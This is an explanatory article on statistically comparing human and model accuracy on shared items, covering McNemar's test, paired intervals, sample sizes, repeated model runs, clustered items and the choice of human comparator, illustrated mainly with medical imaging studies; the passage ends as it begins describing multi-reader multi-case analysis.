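# Comparing human and model accuracy on the same questions, and why the result can change from one setting to another

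## What is compared when a person and a model answer the same questions

To compare human and model accuracy, researchers give the same questions to a person and a machine-learning model, mark each answer right or wrong, and compare the shares of right answers. The questions may be X-rays that a radiologist and a program both read, or photographs that volunteers and an image classifier both name. People then use the result to judge whether the model could do work that humans do now. For example, *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses* (Revell, October 2026) reported that a Microsoft system was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases. According to International Business Times UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* (2026), the study ran under controlled simulation conditions.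 Anyone thinking of buying such a system also wants to know whether it would be more accurate than the doctors in an ordinary clinic. Inferring that from the study's result requires several assumptions, each of which can fail.

### The terms

An item is one question, image or case that both the person and the model answer. For example, *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared people with 20 models that handle images and text together, using 960 items, each an image with a question about it.

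The answer key holds the reference answer to each question, which might be a biopsy result, an expert panel's verdict, or a label entered by whoever built the test. Medical researchers call it the reference standard. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) defines it as the "best available method" for establishing whether a condition is present. That method can still be wrong, and for some conditions specialists have not agreed on which method is best.

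A correctness label is 1 if an answer matches the key and 0 if it does not. Accuracy is the average of these labels over all the items. The accuracy gap is the model's accuracy minus the human's accuracy on the same items, in percentage points, so it is positive when the model is more accurate. If the person had answered an easier set of items, the gap would reflect the difference in difficulty as well as any difference in skill.

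Last, the target population is the set of items, and of people answering them, that someone wants to draw a conclusion about. For a hospital, that might be every chest X-ray it will take next year and the radiologists on its staff. The items in a published test are at best a sample from that population, and often come from a different one.

### The four-cell table

Suppose that a person and a model both answer 1,000 items. Each item then falls into one of four cells.

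| | Model right | Model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human right | 870 | 60 | 930 |
| Human wrong | 40 | 30 | 70 |
| Total | 910 | 90 | 1,000 |

The human's accuracy is 93% and the model's is 91%, so the gap is −2 points. Calculating the same gap item by item is more revealing. Subtracting the human's correctness label from the model's gives 0 on the 900 items where both were right or both were wrong, +1 on the 40 that only the model got right, and −1 on the 60 that only the human got right. These differences add up to −20 over 1,000 items, or −2 points.

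The whole gap comes from the 100 discordant items, which only the person or only the model answered correctly. The other 900 affect the gap only by adding to the total number of items. If both were right on 500 of those 900 and both were wrong on 400, the accuracies would fall to 56% and 54%, but the gap would still be −2 percentage points.

In *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms*, Dietterich (1998) compared two classifiers, which are rules for sorting inputs into classes. He used a table that counts the inputs both classified correctly, neither did, only the first did, and only the second did. Dietterich studied trained algorithms, but the same arithmetic works for any source of answers, including a human expert. If two answerers are equally accurate, the number of questions only the first got right equals the number only the second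 got right, and both numbers can be greater than zero.

Real counts are similar. In *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists*, a study from Singapore, an AI system and consultant radiologists agreed on 84.1% of readings and disagreed on the other 319. The AI was right in 174 of those and the consultants in 145, so the AI led by 29 readings out of roughly 2,000. The 319 readings came from 145 patients, so the same patient often counts more than once.

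### Agreement, teamwork and the cost of mistakes

The same two accuracies can come from different values in the four cells. In every row of the table below, the human scores 93% and the model scores 91%, a gap of −2 points.

| | Both right | Only human right | Only model right | Both wrong | Same correctness label | Error consistency | At least one right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | 870 | 60 | 40 | 30 | 90% | 0.32 | 97% |
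| Human errs only where the model does | 910 | 20 | 0 | 70 | 98% | 0.86 | 93% |
| The two never err together | 840 | 90 | 70 | 0 | 84% | −0.09 | 100% |

The gap therefore doesn't measure agreement, meaning how far the human and the model succeed and fail on the same items. Two accurate answerers will match on most items by chance, so the raw share of matches overstates how alike they are. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, correct for this with a measure they call error consistency. They first calculate how often two answerers with these accuracies would match if their errors were unrelated. In the running example that is 0.93 × 0.91 + 0.07 × 0.09, or about 0.853, while the observed share is 0.900. Error consistency is the excess over chance divided by the largest possible excess, which here is (0.900 − 0.853) / (1 − 0.853), or about 0.32. A value of 0 means the two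 match only as often as chance predicts.

Geirhos and colleagues found error-consistency values close to zero when they compared people with the image classifiers of the time on line drawings and on pictures that combined one object's shape with another's texture. *LAION-C* (2025) gives a range of 0.15 to 0.45 for newer vision models, which is higher but still far below 1. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* (Ying, Collins and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes "human-level" models, which match people's accuracy, from "human-like" models, which share people's pattern of errors and doubts, and a model can be either without being the other.

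Agreement between a person and a model does not show that either is correct. According to the FDA guidance, two tests "could agree and both be wrong". A model will often disagree with a doctor whether it is more or less accurate than the doctor, and only an answer key can show which it is. In *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children*, a study of children with brittle bones, the AI's answer differed from that of most radiologists 86 times, and the radiologists were right in 76 of those.

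Joint accuracy, the accuracy that the human and the model reach together, is a separate quantity. In the running example, it would be 97% if the team always chose the right answer when only one member had it, and 87% if the team always chose the wrong answer in those cases. A real team's accuracy depends largely on whether the person can tell when to trust the model. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes two tasks from one earlier experiment, with the same interface and an AI that was 73% accurate in both. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were 55% accurate alone and 69% accurate with the AI, which is worse than the AI alone. In classifying birds, people were 81% accurate alone and 90% accurate with the AI.

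Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023, most of which left the final decision to the human. On average, the human-AI teams did worse than the better of their two members, and the losses occurred when the AI alone outperformed the human alone. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), however, an AI rater was more accurate than the majority vote of human raters, and a hybrid of the two was more accurate than the AI. A model that is less accurate than people can still be useful. Each of the 20 models that Kang and colleagues tested, including the weak ones, correctly answered at least 32 items that the human majority got wrong. In *Artificial intelligence‐based diagnosis of non‐displaced femoral neck fractures shows excellent sensitivity*, only 2 of 197 hip fractures were missed by both the radiologist and the AI. Acting whenever either one flagged a fracture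 would have caught the other 195, but it would also have meant acting on the false alarms of both.

Accuracy counts a false alarm and a missed case equally, even when one does more harm than the other. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) illustrates this with syphilis. Accuracy gives one point for treating an infected patient, one point for leaving a healthy patient untreated, and none for either error. It therefore gives a missed infection the same weight as a needless course of treatment, which hardly any clinic would accept.

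Medical studies measure the two kinds of error separately. Sensitivity is the share of cases with the condition that the answerer calls positive, and specificity is the share of cases without it that the answerer calls negative. In the FDA's worked example, 51 of 220 people have the condition. The test is positive for 44 of them, a sensitivity of 86.3%, and negative for 168 of the other 169, a specificity of 99.4%. Its accuracy is 212 out of 220, or 96.4%. Accuracy is an average of sensitivity and specificity, weighted by prevalence, the share of cases with the condition. It is closer to specificity here because most of the people don't have the condition.

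A person and a model can have nearly the same accuracy but make different kinds of errors. *The AI implementation gap in trauma radiography* compares an AI working alone with radiologists who could consult it, over 1,143 cases. The AI's accuracy was 94.1% and the radiologists' was 93.4%. The AI missed fewer fractures (its sensitivity was 93.5%, against 90.0% for the radiologists) but raised more false alarms (its specificity was 94.6%, against 96.7%).

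Weighting errors by the harm they do can reverse the ranking. Suppose that in the running example the model finds 20 more cases of disease than the human does but raises 40 more false alarms. The human still gets 20 more items right, so the gap is still −2 points. But if a missed case does more than twice as much harm as a false alarm, the model's errors do less total harm than the human's, even though the model is less accurate.

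### From a lead here to a lead there

None of this makes the gap a bad measure. Where the decision is which of two answerers will be right more often, it is the correct one. The difficulty is that people nearly always measure it in one place and apply it in another. They reason that the model was more accurate than the people here, so it will be more accurate there. Written out, that inference needs four premises:

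1. The measured lead is not chance.
2. The people tested stand for those who would do the work.
3. The answer key and the choice of questions favour neither side.
4. The new setting resembles the old one in everything that moves the gap.

Therefore the model will be more accurate in the new setting too. (Where the human is ahead, as in the running example, the same argument runs with the names exchanged.)

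A model's lead over a person is due to chance if the discordant questions, those that only one of them answered correctly, happened to favour the model, and another sample from the same source could as easily have favoured the person. Dietterich notes that one of two classifiers may do better on a particular random test set even though they would tie over the whole population, and that this is a pressing problem when test sets are small. Significance tests and confidence intervals quantify the risk, but not every comparison includes them. *Image-based artificial intelligence for preoperative differentiation of pancreatic cancer from pancreatitis*, a pooled analysis of eight studies, reports a sensitivity of 88% for AI and 77% for clinicians, but the underlying studies included no formal test of the paired answers.

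The second premise fails if the people tested are more or less skilled than those who would do the work, or answer under different conditions. A difference in conditions alone can change the result. In Kang and colleagues' study, 13 of the 20 models beat people who saw each image for 80 milliseconds, but on the same items only six of those models beat people who read the question first and then looked for as long as they liked. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI models in chemistry and biology, therefore calls for developers to state how many people took the test, what qualifications they had and how the developers recruited them.

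An answer key favours the person or the model if it marks that side's correct answers wrong less often than the other's, and a set of questions favours a side if it over-represents what that side finds easy. Ying and colleagues had 117 volunteers answer items from nine published benchmarks, mostly on social and moral judgement, and the volunteers' answers matched the keys only 69.7% of the time. On one benchmark, which involved recognising supportive remarks, they did worse than guessing. People are probably not that bad at recognising a supportive remark, so the key is more likely to be wrong.

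The gap between human and model accuracy changes in a new setting if anything that differs there, such as the mix of cases or the equipment, affects one side's accuracy more than the other's. Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, tested people and models on a well-known set of photographs and on a second set, ImageNetV2. The people were equally accurate on both, but every model was less accurate on ImageNetV2.

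Collecting more items of the same kind helps only with the first premise. According to the FDA guidance on diagnostic tests, adding subjects does not reduce bias. But the conclusion can still be true when a premise is false. For example, if the doctors in a study were better than those in a nearby clinic, the model's lead in that clinic might well be larger than the one the study measured.

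## Measuring the gap between one person and one model

More items do help establish the first premise, that the measured lead is not due to chance. Suppose the 1,000 items in the running example are a random sample from a large pool, such as all the scans a hospital took last year. Another 1,000 scans from that pool would give a slightly different gap. The methods below estimate how much the gap could vary between such samples for a particular person and model. Testing other people would add variation, which the next section covers.

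### McNemar's test

In the running example, only the human was right on 60 items and only the model was right on 40. If the two were equally accurate over the whole pool, each discordant item would be equally likely to favour either. McNemar's test (1947) measures how surprising a 60–40 split would be in that case.

A hundred tosses of a fair coin give 50 heads on average, with a standard deviation of √100 / 2 = 5. Sixty is two standard deviations above that average. The usual form of the calculation squares the difference between the two counts and divides by their sum:

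(60 − 40)² / (60 + 40) = 4.0

If the person and the model are equally accurate, this statistic approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom. A value of 4.0 therefore gives a p-value of about 0.046, just below the conventional threshold of 0.05. The p-value is the probability of a split at least this uneven if the two were equally accurate, not the probability that they are equally accurate.

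The 900 items on which both were right or both were wrong play no part in the test. (This can also save labelling work, as a later section explains.)

McNemar's test compares accuracy only if its inputs record whether each answer was correct. In *An artificial intelligence model to detect abnormal ejection fraction*, Raikhelkar, Bai and colleagues (2026) compared an AI with chest radiologists at spotting a weakly pumping heart on a CT scan. On 90 scans, the AI made 13 errors and one of the radiologists made 18, and the study reports a McNemar p-value of 0.0009. The smallest p-value those error counts allow is about 0.06. It occurs if the radiologist made all of the AI's errors and five more, leaving five scans that only the AI got right. A fair coin lands the same way five times in a row with probability 2/32, or about 0.06. The researchers ran the test on the predictions themselves, so it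 compared how often the AI and the radiologist called a scan abnormal, which can differ greatly even between two equally accurate readers.

The study gives enough detail about a second hospital to do the test on correctness. Of 100 scans, the AI got 15 wrong and the radiologist 43, including five that both got wrong. So only the AI was right on 38 scans and only the radiologist on 10. The statistic is 28² / 48, or 16.3, and p is about 0.00005. The reported value was about 0.00000000001, but with either value, the AI's lead on these scans is very unlikely to be chance.

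### The interval around the gap

A confidence interval shows how large the gap might be, which a p-value doesn't. The item-by-item differences from the previous section average −0.02. Their squares average 0.10, because 100 of the 1,000 differences are +1 or −1 and the rest are 0, so the variance of the differences is 0.10 − 0.02² = 0.0996. Dividing by 1,000 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.00998, or 1.0 percentage point. The 95% confidence interval is the gap plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or −4.0 to −0.04 points. The human is probably ahead, by anything from almost nothing to 4 points.

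Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends this paired calculation for comparing two language models, and it works equally well for a model and a person. The alternative is to treat the two sets of answers as if they came from separate samples. The variances of the two accuracies then simply add up:

(0.93 × 0.07 + 0.91 × 0.09) / 1,000 = 0.000147

The standard error is 1.2 points and the interval is −2 ± 2.4, or −4.4 to +0.4. It includes zero, so anyone relying on it would conclude that the data show no clear difference. People make the same mistake informally when they draw that conclusion from overlapping error bars, which here run from 91.4% to 94.6% for the human and from 89.2% to 92.8% for the model.

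The paired interval is narrower because some items are hard for both the person and the model. A sample with too many of these items lowers both accuracies but hardly changes the gap between them. The more often the person and the model miss the same items, the more pairing narrows the interval.

Many published comparisons give two accuracies and a p-value but no interval. Hirji and Fagerland (2011), in *Calculating unreported confidence intervals for paired data*, show that in large samples a reader can calculate the missing interval from these figures. In the running example, a p-value of 0.046 means that the 2.0-point gap is 2.0 standard errors, so the standard error is 1.0 point. The human was ahead by 20 items, so the number of discordant items is (20 / 2.0)² = 100. These calculations only work if the p-value came from a paired test of correctness, which the CT study's did not.

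### When few items are discordant

The chi-squared approximation becomes unreliable when there are few discordant items. The exact version of McNemar's test avoids it by calculating the coin-toss probabilities directly. *Structured Clinical Memory as Context for Probabilistic Decision Models* (2026) compared one AI system with and without stored notes on 120 clinical questions. The system got 108 right without the notes and 112 right with them. Only six questions were discordant, split five to one in favour of the notes. The probability that six tosses of a fair coin split at least that unevenly is 14/64, or 0.22. A split of six to nil would have given 0.03. With five or fewer discordant items, no result can reach 0.05 on the exact test.

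The exact test is also too strict. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, calculated how often each version of the test would wrongly find a difference in 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs and no real difference. A test at the 5% level should do so 5% of the time. The exact test averaged 2.0%, and the chi-squared test with a "continuity correction", a common adjustment for small samples, averaged 1.9%. The plain chi-squared test averaged 4.3% and sometimes exceeded 5%, but never 5.4%. Fagerland and colleagues favour a compromise, the mid-p test, which counts only half the probability of the observed split. It averaged 3.5% and never exceeded 5%.

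In the running example, the choice of test decides whether the result counts as significant. The plain and mid-p tests both give p = 0.046, while the exact and continuity-corrected tests both give 0.057. The last two remain common, although Fagerland and colleagues advise against them in any situation. *MRI-Eval* (2026), a set of questions about MRI scanners for language models, used the exact test for fewer than 25 discordant items and the continuity-corrected test for 25 or more. *TRIAGE*, a review of statistics for clinical AI, describes the mid-p test as often the better choice for small and moderate samples. Still, a move from 0.057 to 0.046 is no reason to change one's mind about a model, because both values come from the same 60 and 40 items.

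The simple interval is also unreliable in small samples. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, simulated test results for which they knew the true accuracy. For a single model and 100 questions, the usual 95% interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. The usual intervals for paired comparisons also contained the true value less than 95% of the time on small sets.

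Two better intervals are widely used. Newcombe's combines separate intervals for the two accuracies, each confined to the range 0% to 100%, and allows for how strongly the answers correlate. Tango's contains every value of the true gap that a McNemar-style test would not reject. For the clinical questions above, where the gain was 3.3 points, the simple interval is −0.6 to +7.3 points, Newcombe's is −1.3 to +8.6 and Tango's is −0.9 to +8.7. The better intervals are wider and extend further above the gain than below it. In the running example, with 100 discordant items, Tango's interval is within 0.1 points of the simple one at both ends. *Paired contrasts*, a guide to the ratesci package for the statistical language R, now recommends a refinement of Tango's interval that also corrects for skewness.

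### How many items are enough

Before running a comparison, investigators can work out how many items they need. They have to choose the smallest gap they care about, δ, and guess the share of items that will be discordant, ψ. For a test at the 5% level with 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a gap of that size if it exists, the number of items is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × ψ / δ²

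With 10% of items discordant and a gap of 2 points, the number of items needed is 7.84 × 0.10 / 0.0004, or about 1,960. (*Blinded sample size re-estimation in a comparative diagnostic accuracy study* sets out a more exact formula by Miettinen, which gives about 1,940.) The running example had 1,000 items, so it had only about a 50% chance of finding a true 2-point gap. Halving the gap quadruples the number of items needed, so a 1-point gap takes about 7,840.

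The discordant share matters as much as the gap. The table below shows the three cases from the previous section, which all have a gap of −2 points on 1,000 items.

| | Only human right | Only model right | McNemar's statistic | p | 95% interval, points | Items for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human errs only where the model does | 20 | 0 | 20.0 | below 0.001 | −2.9 to −1.1 | 390 |
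| Running example | 60 | 40 | 4.0 | 0.046 | −4.0 to −0.04 | 1,960 |
| The two never err together | 90 | 70 | 2.5 | 0.11 | −4.5 to +0.5 | 3,140 |

The discordant share is hard to guess. It can't be smaller than the accuracy gap, and if the person's errors are unrelated to the model's, it is p + q − 2pq, where p and q are their accuracies. For accuracies of 93% and 91%, those values are 2% and 14.7%, which leaves a wide range of possible sample sizes. A pilot study is the obvious way to narrow that range. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) found that for two language models with similar accuracy p, the variance of the paired difference, which is nearly the same as the discordant share, is usually close to p(1 − p), or about 8% at 91% accuracy. A person and a model probably share fewer errors than two language models do, so a larger guess is safer.

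Small test sets can only detect very large gaps. *SudoBench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents stay within what a user has authorised, has 45 scenarios for each comparison. If ten of them are discordant, the difference is significant under the exact test only if they split at least nine to one, an observed gap of 18 points. The benchmark's results tables mark differences that are statistically significant but smaller than the test could reliably detect. This is sensible because significant results from small studies tend to exaggerate the true gap. With 1,000 items, 10% of them discordant, an observed gap must be about 2 points or more to be significant. If the true gap is 1 point, every significant result will therefore either be at least about double the true gap or have the wrong sign.

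Testing many gaps can also produce false positives. If 20 models were each exactly as accurate as a person, on average one of the 20 comparisons would still be significant at the 5% level. *MRI-Eval* compared each pair of models in nine categories of question and multiplied the p-values by nine to compensate. Someone who picks the best of 20 models and tests only that one needs a similar correction or a new set of questions.

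### The probability that the model is ahead

Most people who ask whether a lead is due to chance want to know the probability that the model is really ahead. A Bayesian calculation gives that probability, which a p-value does not, but it requires a prior, an assumption about what was plausible before anyone saw the data.

The unknowns are the four cells' shares of the whole pool. A common prior is the Dirichlet distribution with parameters (1, 1, 1, 1), which treats every combination of shares as equally likely. The update adds each cell's count to that cell's parameter. In the running example, this gives a Dirichlet with parameters 871 (both right), 61 (only the human right), 41 (only the model right) and 31 (both wrong). Bowyer and colleagues use the same prior and update for a table of true and false positives and negatives.

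A computer then draws thousands of sets of four shares from this distribution and counts how often the "only model right" share exceeds the "only human right" share. This happens in about 2.3% of draws, which is the probability, given the prior, that the model is more accurate than this person on the pool the items came from. That probability is exactly half the mid-p value of 0.046, and with this prior the same relation holds for any table in which the two discordant counts differ.

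The draws also give probabilities for the size of the gap. There is about an 84% probability that the human is ahead by more than 1 point, and the same probability that the model is less than 3 points behind.

The prior adds the equivalent of one item to each cell, which hardly matters with 1,000 items but does with 20. It also doesn't include outside knowledge. Someone with good evidence that similar models usually beat similar people could reasonably use a prior that favours the model, and would get more than 2%. Bowyer and colleagues use broad priors because a more specific one is easy to dispute and can bias the result.

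### Why "no significant difference" is not equality

A comparison may find no significant difference because the two answerers are equally accurate or because it had too few items to detect a difference. *PersonalAI 2.0* (Menschikov, Iskornev and colleagues, 2026) called its question-answering system "comparable" to a rival on two sets of questions because McNemar's test gave p above 0.05. The system was 3 points behind on 500 questions and 2 points behind on 1,000. A confidence interval centred on −3 that includes zero must also include −6, so the result on the first set is as compatible with a 6-point deficit as with a tie.

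To show that a model is about as good as a person, investigators need to set a non-inferiority margin in advance, which is how much worse the model can be and still be acceptable. In *Assessing non-inferiority for binary matched-pairs data with missing values*, which covers paired yes-or-no data, the starting hypothesis is that the new method is worse by at least the margin, and the data have to rule that out. In practice, the model passes if the whole 95% interval for the gap lies above minus the margin.

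In the running example, the interval is −4.0 to −0.04 points, so the model passes the non-inferiority test with a margin of 5 points but fails with a margin of 3. At the 5-point margin, the model is non-inferior and also significantly less accurate than the human. These results are compatible because the human's lead is probably real but less than 5 points.

The conclusion then depends on the margin. A hospital that reads 10,000 scans a year and accepts a 5-point margin accepts up to 500 additional errors a year. Investigators who choose the margin after seeing the confidence interval can nearly always find one that the model passes. A non-inferiority test also needs many items. If the person and the model are equally accurate and 10% of items are discordant, an 80% chance of ruling out a 2-point deficit takes about 1,960 items, the same number as detecting a 2-point gap.

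### Answers that change from run to run

A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so it can answer the same question correctly on one run and wrongly on the next. The measured gap therefore depends on chance in the model's answers as well as in the choice of questions.

Miller's remedy is to run the model several times on each item and use the average as its score for that item. If the model is right on three runs out of five and the human is right, the difference on that item is 0.6 − 1 = −0.4. McNemar's test doesn't apply to such fractions, but the paired standard error does. It is the standard deviation of the differences divided by the square root of the number of items, which is still 1,000. Treating five runs on 1,000 items as 5,000 independent items makes the interval far too narrow.

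Averaging over repeated runs reduces only the part of the variance that comes from the model's randomness. Miller gives an example where the chance of a right answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the items. Two runs per item cut the variance of the model's accuracy by a third and four runs cut it by half, but no number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of items.

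Miller advises against making the model less random instead by lowering a setting called temperature. At temperature zero, a model that had a 60% chance of answering a true-or-false question correctly will always get it right, and one that had a 40% chance will always get it wrong. In Miller's example, this triples the variance between items, which averaging cannot remove. Lowering the temperature may also change the model's accuracy, so that the test no longer measures the model that people will use.

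A majority vote over several runs has a similar drawback. *DRBENCHER* (2026), a test for AI research agents, ran each model three times on 268 questions and applied McNemar's test to the majority results. If a model gets a question right 60% of the time, the majority of three runs is right 65% of the time. The vote is the right measure for someone who will run the model three times and take the majority answer, but the average is the right one for someone who will run it once.

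Wang measured how much averaging helps when comparing two language models. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two typical models with accuracies near 50% would have to differ by about 11 percentage points to reach p < 0.05 if the analysis ignored pairing, 8 points if it used pairing, and 2 to 4 points if it used both pairing and averaging.

Averaging over repeated runs helps less when one side is a person. A person normally answers each item once and can't forget it before a second try, so only the model's results can be averaged. In another of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, going from one run to ten on both sides lowers the smallest gap that the test can reliably detect from 13.2 points to 7.5. Averaging only one side lowers it to 10.8. Wang's large gains also depend on language models finding the same questions hard, which Wang attributes to similar training. People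 and models share fewer errors, so more of the variance comes from the choice of items, which averaging over runs doesn't reduce.

Some reports use the spread of a model's score over repeated runs as its error bar. Wang points out that this ignores the choice of questions. A model that always gives the same answers would have an error bar of zero, even on a test of ten questions.

### Several items from one patient

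Everything so far treats the items as independent draws from the pool, but they often come in clusters, such as four images of one patient or ten questions about one text. If a metal implant makes the model misread one image, it will probably cause errors on that patient's other images too, so the four images carry less information than four images of different patients.

Clustered standard errors allow for correlation between items from the same patient. In Miller's paired version, the investigator takes the difference between the person's and the model's scores on each item, subtracts the average difference, and adds up the results within each patient. The investigator then squares each patient's total, adds up the squares, takes the square root of that sum, and divides it by the number of items to get the standard error. If a patient's differences tend to fall on the same side of the average,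 the totals are large and so is the standard error. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, Miller found that the clustered standard error of a single model's score was three times the ordinary one. On RACE-H, another reading test, it was only 10% larger.

Researchers can roughly estimate the effect in advance. With m items per cluster and a correlation of ρ between items in the same cluster, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ, called the design effect. If the 1,000 items in the running example were four images each from 250 patients, and ρ was 0.2, the design effect would be 1.6. The standard error would rise from 1.0 to 1.26 points, and the interval would become −4.5 to +0.5. The human's lead would no longer be significant, and detecting a 2-point gap would take over 3,100 images. The relevant ρ is the correlation between the differences, not between the accuracies,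 so a patient whose images are hard for both the human and the model doesn't increase the variance, because the shared difficulty cancels out.

In the Singapore mammography study from the previous section, the AI led 174 to 145 in the disagreements. McNemar's statistic is therefore 29² / 319, or 2.6, and p is about 0.10. Many of those readings came from the same patients, so the evidence for the AI's lead is probably even weaker.

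Another option is the cluster bootstrap, which repeatedly draws whole clusters at random, with replacement, and recalculates the gap each time. *Visible Reasoning Is Not a Universal Optimizer* (2026) did this 4,000 times with 304 queries, each used under many conditions, and took the middle 95% of the results as the interval. Drawing single answers would have made the interval too narrow.

Both methods are unreliable when there are few clusters. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested this with mathematics problems made from templates by changing the names and numbers. A model's score on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when the problems came from only ten templates. With ten templates, ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score about half the time, and cluster bootstrap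 intervals contained it 85% of the time. For sets of 40 programming tasks from two software projects, the bootstrap figure fell to 53%. Bowyer and colleagues likewise found that clustered standard errors give intervals that are too narrow on small sets, and recommend a Bayesian model that includes the clusters.

Qiu estimates ρ from other data, such as earlier models' results on the same test, and widens the ordinary interval by the square root of the design effect. For single scores, this brought the share of intervals containing the true score back to between 93% and 98%. Using this method to compare a person with a model would require earlier results from both on the same items, which few test sets have. Investigators can more easily avoid the problem when they collect the items. In Qiu's data, going from five to ten problems per template lowered the standard deviation by only about 2%,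 so an investigator who can collect 1,000 images should take them from as many patients as possible.

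## Which people, and which kinds of question

The intervals in the previous section describe one particular person. A hospital considering a model wants to know how it compares with the hospital's own radiologists, few or none of whom will have taken part in the study. Premise 2 covers this step from the people tested to the people who would do the work. It can fail because a study tested too few people, or the wrong ones. It can also fail because people and models are good at different kinds of question, so one overall accuracy gap describes neither kind well.

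### Four meanings of "the human"

Medical researchers use the word "reader" for a person whose answers they compare with a model's, such as a radiologist who reads scans. In the running example, the reader scored 93% on the 1,000 items and the model scored 91%. Suppose two more readers answer the same items and score 88% and 83%. "The human" could now mean the average of the three readers, the best of them, their majority vote, or a new reader from the same profession.

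| Human comparator | Accuracy | Accuracy gap, points |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the three readers | 88% | +3 |
| Best of the three | 93% | −2 |
| Majority vote, if the readers' errors are unrelated | 96.2% | −5.2 |
| Majority vote, if weaker readers miss everything that stronger ones miss | 88% | +3 |
| New reader from the same profession | about 78% to 98% | −7 to +13 |

The model beats the average reader and loses to the best one on the same 1,000 items. Whether it beats the readers' majority vote depends on how their errors overlap. If their errors are unrelated, two readers rarely err together, so the vote is nearly always right. If they all err on the same items, the vote is wrong whenever the reader with the middle score is wrong, so it scores 88%.

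The best guess for a new reader's accuracy is also 88%, but with much more uncertainty. The three readers' scores have a standard deviation of 5 points. If that were the true spread in the profession, and accuracies followed a normal distribution around 88%, the model would beat 73% of readers. Three people are too few to establish either the average or the spread, and allowing for that lowers the chance that the model beats the next reader to about 67%.

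The right human comparison depends on what the model would replace. A hospital that gives each scan to whichever radiologist is free should compare the model with its radiologists' average accuracy, weighted by how many scans each one reads. A screening programme where several people read every scan should use the accuracy of their joint decisions. A buyer whose staff were not in the study needs an estimate of how accurate a new reader would be. The best reader's accuracy is relevant only if that person could do all the work, which is rare.

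The best score in a group is also partly luck. If 20 readers all had a true accuracy of 88% and each answered 100 items, the highest score would be about 94% on average. Researchers can avoid this bias by choosing the best reader on half the items and measuring that reader's accuracy on the other half.

In published comparisons, the result depends on which people are tested. In *An International Non-Inferiority Study for the Benchmarking of AI*, 204 radiologists from 11 countries and eight commercial AI models read the same X-rays and mammograms. Overall, the radiologists did much better, with an average AUC of 0.96 compared with 0.87 for the AI models. AUC is the probability of rating a random case with the condition as more suspicious than a random case without it. But on mammograms, the AI was non-inferior to the least experienced radiologists.

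A group doesn't have to decide by majority, either. *Multi-modal artificial intelligence for the combination of automated 3D breast ultrasound* tested an AI that combined ultrasound with mammograms. At the same specificity, it was at least as sensitive as single radiologists. It only matched a panel of four, which found 93.2% of cancers at a specificity of 32.7%, meaning the panel raised a false alarm for about two thirds of the women without cancer. At another setting, the AI found 81.1% of cancers at a specificity of 95.5%, which many screening programmes would prefer.

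The choice of human comparator can also affect how the model is set up. Most medical AI produces a score, and investigators choose the threshold above which a case counts as positive. According to *Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms*, one well-known study set different thresholds for the different groups of readers it compared with the AI. Reports on language models are often vaguer about the human comparator. *STREAM (ChemBio)* notes that they may claim a score "above human average" without defining how expert the humans were.

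### Three radiologists and one AI

A study of intussusception, a bowel emergency in children, shows how much one radiologist can affect the comparison. In this condition, one part of the bowel slides into the next and can block it. Ultrasound shows it clearly, but many children first have a plain X-ray, on which it is hard to see. *External Validation of an Upgraded AI Model for Screening Ileocolic Intussusception* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared an AI with three radiologists on X-rays of 158 children from two hospitals. According to ultrasound, 49 of the children had the condition. The accuracies below are calculated from the published sensitivities and specificities.

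| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 81.7% | 81.7% | 82% |
| First-year resident | 59.2% | 55.0% | 56% |
| Second-year resident | 42.9% | 87.2% | 73% |
| Paediatric radiologist | 46.9% | 89.0% | 76% |
| The three radiologists pooled | 49.7% | 77.1% | 69% |

The AI raised fewer false alarms than the three radiologists pooled together, but only because of the first-year resident. The other two radiologists each raised fewer than the AI, although neither difference was statistically significant. Without the resident, the radiologists' pooled specificity would have been 88.1%, and the AI's would have been 6.4 points lower than theirs instead of 4.6 points higher.

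The AI's lead in sensitivity is much more secure, because it was more than 20 points ahead of every radiologist. It was also more accurate than all three. The first-year resident had the highest sensitivity of the three and the lowest specificity, so some of the resident's false alarms probably came from a greater readiness to call an X-ray abnormal. A majority vote of the three would have raised fewer false alarms. If the radiologists' errors were unrelated, the vote would have had a specificity of about 89% and a sensitivity of about 49%.

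Lee and colleagues report p < 0.001 for the pooled difference in specificity, but that value seems too small for the counts. Even if the disagreements fell in the pattern most favourable to the AI, an analysis that treats each child as a cluster gives a p-value of about 0.02. That analysis treats these three radiologists as the only ones of interest. A t-test that treats them as a sample from the profession gives a 95% interval of −43 to +52 points for the AI's lead in specificity, which is so wide that it provides almost no information. The researchers acknowledge that three readers are few. They also picked the three to cover a range of experience, so the average applies to a department with two residents for every specialist.

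### Readers and items as two samples

Multi-reader multi-case analysis treats the readers and the items (the "cases") as two separate samples. For each reader and item, subtract the reader's correctness label from the model's. The method splits that difference into four parts:

difference = average gap + reader effect + item effect + residual

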